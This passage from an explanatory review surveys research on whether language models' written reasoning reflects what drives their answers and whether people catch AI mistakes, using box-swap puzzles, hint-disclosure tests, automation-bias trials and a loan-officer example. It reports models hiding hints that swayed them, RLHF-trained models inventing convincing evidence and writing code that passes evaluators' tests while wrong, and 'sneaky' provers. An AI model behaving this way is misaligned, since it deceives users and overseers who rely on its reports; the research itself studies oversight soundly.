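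For example, if the boxes hold A, B, C, D and the first instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2, the model writes B, A, C, D. Xin replaces this with another possible arrangement, such as D, A, C, B, and lets the model continue. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written step will write D, A, B, C. A model that has kept track in some other way will write the correct arrangement, B, A, D, C. There are only 24 arrangements and each has exactly one correct successor, so telling the two cases apart requires no human judgment.

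Xin ran 25 open models on 1,800 of these puzzles. In the Qwen3 family, final answers followed the altered step 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion. The rate also rose in Gemma 3, from 27% at 1 billion parameters to 98% at 12 billion, and in Llama 3, from 7% at 1 billion to 73% at 8 billion. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 models that had been further trained to turn them from raw text predictors into assistants.

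| Parameters | Written steps correct up to the edit | Answer follows the altered step | Correct without steps, 2 swaps | Correct without steps, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 93% | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 96% | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 89% | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 100% | 58% | 4% |

A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. So even the largest of these models could not do four swaps without writing them down.

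Across all 25 models, the rate of following the edit rose with the share of runs in which the model's own steps were right (a correlation of 0.99). Models that were equally good at the puzzle depended on their steps about equally, whatever their size or family. Assistant training made little difference by itself. From 4 billion parameters upwards, versions with and without it differed by at most three percentage points.

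The close link to skill is again a problem, because a model that can't track boxes can't carry an altered arrangement forward either. Xin therefore looked separately at puzzles where the model's steps had been right up to the edit. On these puzzles, the smallest Qwen3 models followed the edit about 40% of the time instead of 16–18%. Among the 12 models that were reasonably good at the puzzle, the rate still rose with size.

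Xin takes this to mean that a larger model's answer depends more on its steps, even when the smaller model gets the steps right. The breakdown of outcomes only partly supports that reading. When the smallest models failed to follow an edit, they went back to the true arrangement in only 3–4% of cases and mostly wrote some other wrong arrangement. A small model could be relying on the altered step and then making a mistake in the remaining swaps, even if it was right earlier. The rise from 16% to 100% may therefore mainly reflect growing skill at carrying steps forward. The evidence is firmer for the largest models, which could continue from either arrangement and nearly always continued from the written one.

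The experiment covered a narrow range of models and tasks. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models in use. Xin switched off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, so the results don't cover models that reason at length before they answer. Except in its shortest form, the puzzle can't be solved without written steps, but many of the tasks people give models can be. Although the answer followed the written step, the experiment also can't rule out that the network was doing some other calculation as well.

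#### Dependence relative to difficulty

Xin's results and those of Lanham and colleagues are compatible if dependence on written steps rises and then falls as a model gets better at a particular task. A very weak model can't use the steps, a better one needs them, and a still better one can manage without them, so changing them makes less difference. In the 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did on six of the eight sets of questions. Xin's four-swap puzzles showed only the rise. On the two-swap puzzles, success without written steps grew from 9% to 58% with model size, so Xin expects dependence on short chains to fall eventually.

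How well a model recovers from an altered step also depends on what information remains in the question. Xin cites *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), in which larger models recovered better from errors in mathematical reasoning. An arithmetic error usually contradicts numbers in the question, so a capable model can notice it and recalculate. In the box puzzle, a model can recover only by redoing every earlier swap without writing anything down.

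People give better models harder questions, and models are likely to still need written steps to answer questions near the limit of their ability. The written reasoning is then most informative on the tasks where users most need help. If people kept giving better models the same questions, the steps would gradually stop affecting the answers.

### Do the steps mention what swayed the answer?

Tests of disclosure usually add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) added cues such as a suggested answer, or example questions whose answer was always the first option. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their reasoning never mentioned the cue and justified the answers on other grounds.

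In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint and counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both were among the most capable models of early 2025, so capability alone doesn't produce disclosure. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so readers can't treat length as a sign that reasoning is faithful.

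Two models are too few to show a trend. Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

Overall, models mentioned the hint in 70% of cases, with rates ranging from 40% for the lowest model to 90% for the highest. They mentioned a leaked answer key 79% of the time, a professor's opinion 54% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 36% of the time. Size explained only about 7% of the variation between models. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56% and 81%.

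Size is not the same as capability, however. When the models in Young's study are ranked by accuracy on the questions without hints, the six most accurate disclosed the hint 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the six least accurate. The most accurate model also had the highest disclosure rate. With 12 models from nine developers, this pattern may reflect how particular companies train their models, but it does not support the idea that more capable models disclose hints less often.

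The percentages depend heavily on the test. Young found a 75% disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. He attributed the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as a mention. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Comparisons between models within one experiment are more reliable than any single rate.

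Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared three sizes of Qwen3 model, which removes the differences between developers. A second language model read each model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer would have been different without the hint. Each model's score combined the share of answers changed by the hint that the second model correctly identified with the share of unchanged answers it correctly identified. The models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35%, so the larger model was no more faithful by default.

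They then trained the models to write reasoning that let the second model predict correctly. The larger model's score rose to 70% and the smaller one's to 61%. The trained models still followed hints. One first reasoned that an action was wrong, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's opinion, and did so. Disclosure of hints that argued against an option barely improved, from 53% to 57%. But the results suggest that a larger model has more capacity to report what swayed it, and that ordinary training doesn't make it do so.

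#### Evidence that larger models explain themselves better

In some tests, faithfulness does improve with scale. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 75 models from 13 families gave explanations that reported the factors affecting their decisions. Larger and more capable models did better on all of its measures. Its sample of models is much broader than that of any of the hint experiments.

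In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), each model classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review, and then had to edit it as little as possible so that its own classification would change. The researchers gave the edited text to the same model to check whether the classification changed. Across ten models from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

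Scores rose steeply, but they depend on more than self-knowledge. A model that knows what a negative review looks like can change "wonderful" to "dreadful" and flip the classification of almost any competent classifier, including its own. When the researchers asked models to name their reasons before editing, the edits matched human reasons better but flipped the classification less often, so explanations that looked more sensible were sometimes less accurate.

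The tests also differ in what the model has to report. A word in a film review is a legitimate reason for a verdict, and a larger model may be better at identifying it. Other tests use improper reasons, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, which a good answer should not rely on. People seldom give such reasons in the text that models learn from, so a larger model is not necessarily more likely to report them. If this is right, capability improves reports of legitimate reasons more reliably than reports of improper ones. No experiment here has tested both kinds of reason with the same models.

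#### What reaches the user

Users may see less of a model's reasoning than researchers do in these tests. Many reasoning models produce long "thinking" text and then a short answer, and some products show only the answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that the thinking text mentioned the hint about 88% of the time and the answer about 29% of the time. For one model with 117 billion parameters, the figures were 93% and zero.

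Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, also compared the thinking text with the visible answer in individual responses. In 55% of the cases where a model followed a hint, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 12%, neither mentioned it. The explanation users read can therefore be much less complete than the chain of thought behind it, which matters for any study of how people respond to such explanations.

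### Why a model can follow its steps and still leave things out

The results of the box puzzle and the hint experiments can both be right because the experiments changed different things. Xin changed a step and observed what came after it, while the hint experiments changed the prompt and tested whether the steps mentioned the change. The swaps in the box puzzle's question determine everything, so a model has no outside influence to leave out. In the hint experiments, a model may rely on every sentence it writes, even though the hint determined which sentences it wrote.

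In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of several models. The insertions reliably changed the answers, so the answers depended on the reasoning. When asked about the change, the models rarely mentioned the inserted text. Even Qwen3-235B, a large model that disclosed milder insertions more often, mentioned the most extreme ones only 18% of the time.

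Examining a network's internal activity does not yet reliably reveal what its written output leaves out. Li and colleagues studied cases in which a supposed expert's opinion swayed a model's answer. An outside monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven methods of analysing the model's internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change. The mechanism may be spread widely through the network, or the methods may have missed a compact one.

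Another of their experiments showed that reasoning can be open to inspection and still be too hard for the reader to judge. Three language models graded analyses of security flaws in computer code, with access to the code, the written reasoning and a reference answer. They graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, whereas marking every analysis as correct would have been right for 53%.

The written steps are worth checking for the loan officer because the model's answer depends on them. If the model misread the applicant's debts, she can find the mistake in the steps, and correcting it is likely to correct the answer. But she won't learn from the steps that a note from the branch manager led the model to use the 40% limit. She could find that out by removing the note and running the application again.

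## Do people catch fewer mistakes as a model improves?

The loan officer will find a misread debt in the model's written steps only if she reads them. After a year in which the steps were nearly always right, she may stop reading them. If she keeps reading, she may not recognise the mistakes that remain. In either case, her error recovery rate, *r*, falls as the model's accuracy, *a*, rises, but she needs different help in each.

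### Fewer mistakes, less watchfulness

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry about industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper describes plants whose designers automated everything they could and left an operator to watch for faults. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skill when they stop doing the work by hand, yet the faults left to them are the ones the designers could not handle.

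Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in 2010. They found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, that both experts and novices do this, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. An officer who accepts a wrong refusal makes what they call an error of commission, and one who overlooks a forged payslip because the model raised no alarm makes an error of omission. An experiment that shows people advice on every case can measure only errors of commission.

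Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks and occasionally stop to ask the user's permission. Users who approve many requests in a row stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who hand over a task for long enough lose the skills they need to supervise it, which would lower *r* even in someone who is trying hard. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how either effect grows as agents improve.

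People may also miss mistakes simply because they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people labelled images and the share containing a target varied. People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, 10% of the images contained the target, and individuals missed more than half of those. Pooling several people's judgments, which usually reduces mistakes, didn't do so here. If each of three reviewers independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote misses about 57%. Someone checking a model's output is also looking for something that becomes rarer as the model improves, although the targets in these experiments were not AI mistakes.

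People may also have less reason to check a model's answers as it improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers workers who can either submit an AI's answer unchanged or spend effort looking for mistakes. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a worker values at 10p and catches 60% of the AI's errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct answer. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking corrects 6% of answers, so the bonus must be at least £1.67 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 5% the bonus must be at least £3.33, and at 1% it must be at least £16.67. The paper proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This extends a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025).

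#### How far can checking fall?

Less checking doesn't always mean more mistakes get through. In a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, the share of all cases in which the model is wrong and the person doesn't correct it is

**uncaught errors = (1 − a)(1 − r)**

Suppose a bank replaces a model that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time. The table gives the outcome per 100 applications for different amounts of checking.

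| | *a* | *r* | Errors caught | Errors uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Better model, same checking | 0.95 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Better model, less checking | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Better model, hardly any checking | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Still better model, no checking | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

If a model makes half as many errors but people miss twice the share of them, the same number go uncaught. In this example, the better model does harm on this measure only if *r*, the share of errors people catch, falls from 0.60 to below 0.20.

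People can't miss more than 100% of a model's errors, so if a new model cuts errors by a larger share than people were catching before, fewer get through even if nobody checks. For an officer who caught 60% of errors, this holds for any model that removes more than 60% of them, which here means raising accuracy from 90% to above 96%. Participants in the law-test experiment by Cohen and colleagues recovered from only 27.5% of the AI's errors, so a much smaller improvement would be enough for a group like that.

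Uncaught errors are only some of the final mistakes, because people also reject right answers. Suppose the officer accepted 90% of the old model's right answers and accepts 98% of the better one's. If *r* falls from 0.60 to 0.10, uncaught errors rise from 4.0 to 4.5 per 100, but wrongly rejected answers fall from 9.0 to 1.9. Team accuracy rises from 87% to 93.6%. Whether the bank is better off depends on how much the extra uncaught errors cost. The bank also pays for many more reviews per error caught, since the officer now reads 200 applications for each error she catches instead of about 17.

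#### Recruiters with better and worse AI

These calculations assume values for *r*. To find out how people respond to a better model, an experimenter has to give different people models of different quality. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua set out a theory of why a better model might lead to worse decisions, then ran such an experiment with professional recruiters.

In the theory, a person can accept the machine's answer or make an effort to find the right one. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, the effort of checking subtracts 0.1, and checking always finds the right answer. If the machine's answer has an 85% chance of being right, checking is worth the effort, and the final decision is always right. If a better machine's answer has a 92% chance, the person accepts it without checking, so the better machine leads to less accurate decisions. Dell'Acqua assumes perfect checking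 for simplicity, and argues that the same tension would remain if checking only made people more accurate. In this example, though, checking has to be more reliable than the machine. If it were right only 80% of the time, the person would do better to accept either machine's answer.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters and asked each to judge 44 job applications for mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards the results. The estimates in the table adjust for the recruiters' characteristics.

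| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recruiter followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Recruiter's decision right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed the AI's advice more often. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a mediocre AI makes people work harder than that a good one makes them work less. The two AI groups didn't differ significantly in how often recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, which was another measure of effort.

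The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-percentage-point gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was larger, but only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05), on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) notes that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted everything the better AI recommended. The recruiters lost accuracy on this task by overruling the AI too often.

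Collins also notes that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters may have responded to those words more than to the numbers. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly treats workers' effort as depending on how capable they believe the AI is, which may differ from its actual capability. If a bank advertised a new model as excellent, its staff might therefore check the model's work less, even if its accuracy had not changed.

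Dell'Acqua doesn't report how often recruiters corrected the AI's mistakes. The averages in the table imply that they corrected about 95% of the worse AI's mistakes and 52% of the better one's. That would be a large fall in *r*, but the 95% is hard to believe because recruiters got 28% of decisions wrong on their own.

A better model can also lower team accuracy without making anyone less attentive. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses what happens when a person and an AI rely on the same evidence and the person doesn't allow for it. If the officer and the loan model both rely on one wrong entry in a credit file, she treats the model's agreement as a second opinion and counts the same mistake twice. In the paper's mathematical model, a stronger AI can make her less accurate when the overlap is large, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.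 It is more likely to give her new information when the overlap is small.

### Mistakes that are harder to see

If improving a model removes its obvious mistakes first, *r* will fall even if the officer checks just as carefully. Suppose the old model makes ten errors per 100 applications. Six are obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, and she catches them all. Four are subtle, and she misses them. The new model makes only one of the obvious errors but all four of the subtle ones. She now catches one error in five, so *r* has dropped from 0.60 to 0.20, but four errors still get through.

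Removing easy mistakes therefore can't by itself increase the number that people miss. That number rises only if people check less, or if the new model makes convincing mistakes where the old one made obvious ones or none. The strongest evidence that a model can learn to make more convincing mistakes comes from research on language model training.

#### Training for approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the original model so that its answers score well. Raters may approve wrong answers that look right, so training can reward convincing wrong answers as well as correct ones.

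*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with two 7-billion-parameter models. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in separate runs on judgments of similar arguments and on general chatbot preferences. The other model wrote Python programs. People checking programs usually ran only two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

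They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge the models' answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten per program. People approved the answers from after training more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, though the models were barely more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers on items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

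| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, *r* fell from 59% to 35%. On that task, people misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

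The evaluators were as careful as before, but the answers had changed. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence, including official-looking statistics. Its wrong programs were also harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while its wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test.

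Wen and colleagues changed what the training rewarded and left capability almost the same, so they did not test whether a more capable model is harder to check. Models rewarded for correct answers instead of approval became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The danger in this experiment came from rewarding answers that people approved under time pressure. A more capable model might exploit such a reward better, but an experiment on two small models can't show that.

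#### Training for correct answers

Rewarding a model only for correctness can also make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy rose, but the written solutions became unlike human ones, and people with limited time found them harder to judge.

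The researchers then tried to train for both. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it was in a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted when it was in a "sneaky" role. The verifier learned from both kinds of solution, and the researchers repeated the process over several rounds.

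People became better at judging the helpful solutions, though nobody had trained the models on those people's judgments. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Over the same rounds, people got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, as the mistakes in them became subtler. How well a user checks solutions from a model that is trying to help may therefore be a poor guide to how well she would check those from a model trained to fool her.

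#### Wrong answers instead of no answer

People can avoid a model's mistakes most easily when it declines to answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared several families of language models as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. Early models often avoided a question or gave a useless reply. Later ones more often gave a sensible-looking wrong answer, and people frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but there was no level of difficulty at which users could count on the models being right or on people noticing their errors.

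These models date from 2023 or earlier, and today's make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The pattern may still return wherever developers reward models for answering rather than admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that common tests do this. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains. Penalising wrong answers would remove that advantage, so the pattern Zhou and colleagues found isn't an inevitable result of greater capability.

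*AndroidFlux* (2026) describes a system for finding the first mistake an AI agent makes while operating a phone. It detected 70% of the mistakes made by a model with 2 billion parameters but only 38% of those made by a model with 32 billion. The paper attributes such differences to weaker agents making cruder errors. The two rates are the highest and lowest among six agents, which also differed in design. The checker was also an AI, so people might do better or worse.

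Small models can also make errors that are hard to spot. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an Apple language model small enough to run on the company's own devices. Users could not detect its confident errors. Its stated confidence averaged about 99% and was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. So a bank can't assume that a cheaper, weaker model will make obvious mistakes.

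People struggle to catch a model's mistakes on hard questions partly because they know too little to check its answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and was wrong 76 times. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made people much more accurate than they were unaided when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more often than not. A system that sends people only the hardest cases may be sending them the ones they are least able to correct.

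### People misled by wrong advice

Many experiments don't vary capability. Researchers give people deliberately wrong advice and measure its effect on them. This is a good way to measure *r*, but it can't show whether the same people would have been more careful with a weaker model.

#### An AI that breaks down

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated an accurate AI system becoming unreliable. They call their 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but edited its recommendations so that they were right 90% of the time for the first ten recordings,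 then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block, where they were less accurate than the AI, to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Their error recovery rate in the last block was therefore also 58%, and they accepted the other 42% of the AI's errors. They would have been more accurate in that block without the AI.

Half the participants answered before seeing the advice, and those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the recordings hadn't become harder. But in the last block, this group's final answers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice straight away. Participants also lost confidence in their own judgment faster than they lost trust in the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had got worse, and when the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed.

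The trial shows that people can miss a severe failure in a system they believe to be accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the system's earlier good performance. No group used an AI that performed poorly from the start, and the blocks always came in the same order. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so they can't separate the effects of that mismatch and the wrong advice. A real fault might develop more gradually, and a doctor would normally have more information than one recording.

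People may adapt to worse AI advice if they have time. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), researchers cut the quality of an AI's advice partway through a task that scored people on choosing good moves. Performance fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

The same work measured how much misleading advice reduced accuracy in two other tasks. Accuracy fell from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art and from 51% to 44% among professionals judging skin conditions. The tasks differ too much for the comparison to show that expertise protects people. In the art task, people who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them may have resisted bad advice because they resisted advice in general, which raises *r* but lowers the agreement rate, *g*.

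#### Doctors trained to use AI

Knowing how AI fails doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could use their usual reference materials and, optionally, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

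Doctors who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those who received error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages include three cases in which the advice was sound, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the drop on those was about 28 points.

The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias. Zwaan and colleagues replied that the difference is the ordinary effect of misinformation, which can mislead a doctor whatever its source. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group that worked without recommendations, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the comparison group. The harm to the patient is the same under either explanation, but if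 the doctors would have trusted a colleague's note just as much, a warning about AI wouldn't address the cause.

#### Losing "I don't know"

Sometimes the right response is to give no answer, as when the loan officer refers an unclear application to a senior colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to withhold an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

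In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, people declined 44% without AI and 3% with it. When there was no reward for accuracy, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

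Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked the AI slightly less often than participants without these incentives, and those with access to it were right 17% of the time, up from 10%. But they declined only 2% of questions, while people without AI declined 21%. At those rates, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without it. Incentives had a similarly modest effect when the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

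Marcoccia and colleagues chose a failing AI so that nobody could defend the participants' behaviour as sensible trust in a good tool. Their results therefore don't show how often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right. In that case, answering more questions would often be the better choice, and the harm would be limited to the questions the AI got wrong.

#### A normal mix of right and wrong advice

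People can do much better with AI advice even when some of it is wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. Wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer only 1.7% of the time. That percentage is out of all the times a team began with the right answer, not just the times the AI was wrong, so teams may have accepted a much larger share of the AI's errors. Teams passed up 3.9% of their chances to gain from right advice, but when one AI agreed with their own wrong answer, they failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

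## When does an explanation help people catch a wrong answer?

People who design explanations hope that seeing a model's reasons will help users notice when its answer is wrong. If a loan officer can see that the model refused an applicant mainly because of a debt the applicant has since repaid, she can overrule it. In experiments, explanations have sometimes helped people catch wrong answers and sometimes made them more willing to accept whatever the model recommends.

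### Early experiments found no gain

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the participants. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. On such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from it.

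Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants decided whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, or answered LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. One version showed the AI's answer and its confidence, and others added an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the LSAT questions it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared.

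On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

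The AI's confidence was already a good guide to its mistakes, so explanations could add little. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Explanations might have looked more useful if they had been compared with the AI's answer alone, without its confidence.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw highlights were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people may have been able to recognise these mistakes unaided and so learned to distrust the AI. But one of their captions describes the book reviews as having fewer easy cases, which seems to conflict with this explanation.

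A later meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did not outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Because this average covers so many tasks, it can't show what a particular explanation does.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies. People working with AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone when they saw explanations and learned whether their answers were right, but tended to do worse than that when they saw explanations without feedback. Feedback may teach people what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong, but the studies also differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every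 review and still found that explanations added nothing.

### Weighing effort against reward

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the null results to the effort of checking the AI's answer. A person who has that answer can do the task herself, check the answer with the help of the explanation, or accept it, which takes almost no effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. An argument for an LSAT answer may take as much thought to check as the question takes to solve, in which case it saves the reader very little effort.

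In the earlier example of a worker on a bonus, checking an AI that was wrong 10% of the time was worthwhile only if she earned at least £1.67 for each right answer. If an explanation cut the effort of checking from 10p to 2p and she still caught as many errors, checking would be worthwhile at about 33p per right answer.

#### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, using mazes and a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named one as the true exit. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The usual explanation was a coloured line from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then solved mazes without it.

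The first study used easy mazes (10 by 10 squares), medium mazes (25 by 25) and hard mazes (50 by 50). Half of its 340 participants saw the coloured line and half saw only the AI's answer. Without the line, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The line made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard mazes it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

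The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by giving 170 new participants the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line. These participants accepted more wrong answers on both medium and hard mazes than the people who had seen the line. They did about as badly as people with no explanation, so in this task an explanation that was hard to use didn't make people trust the AI more.

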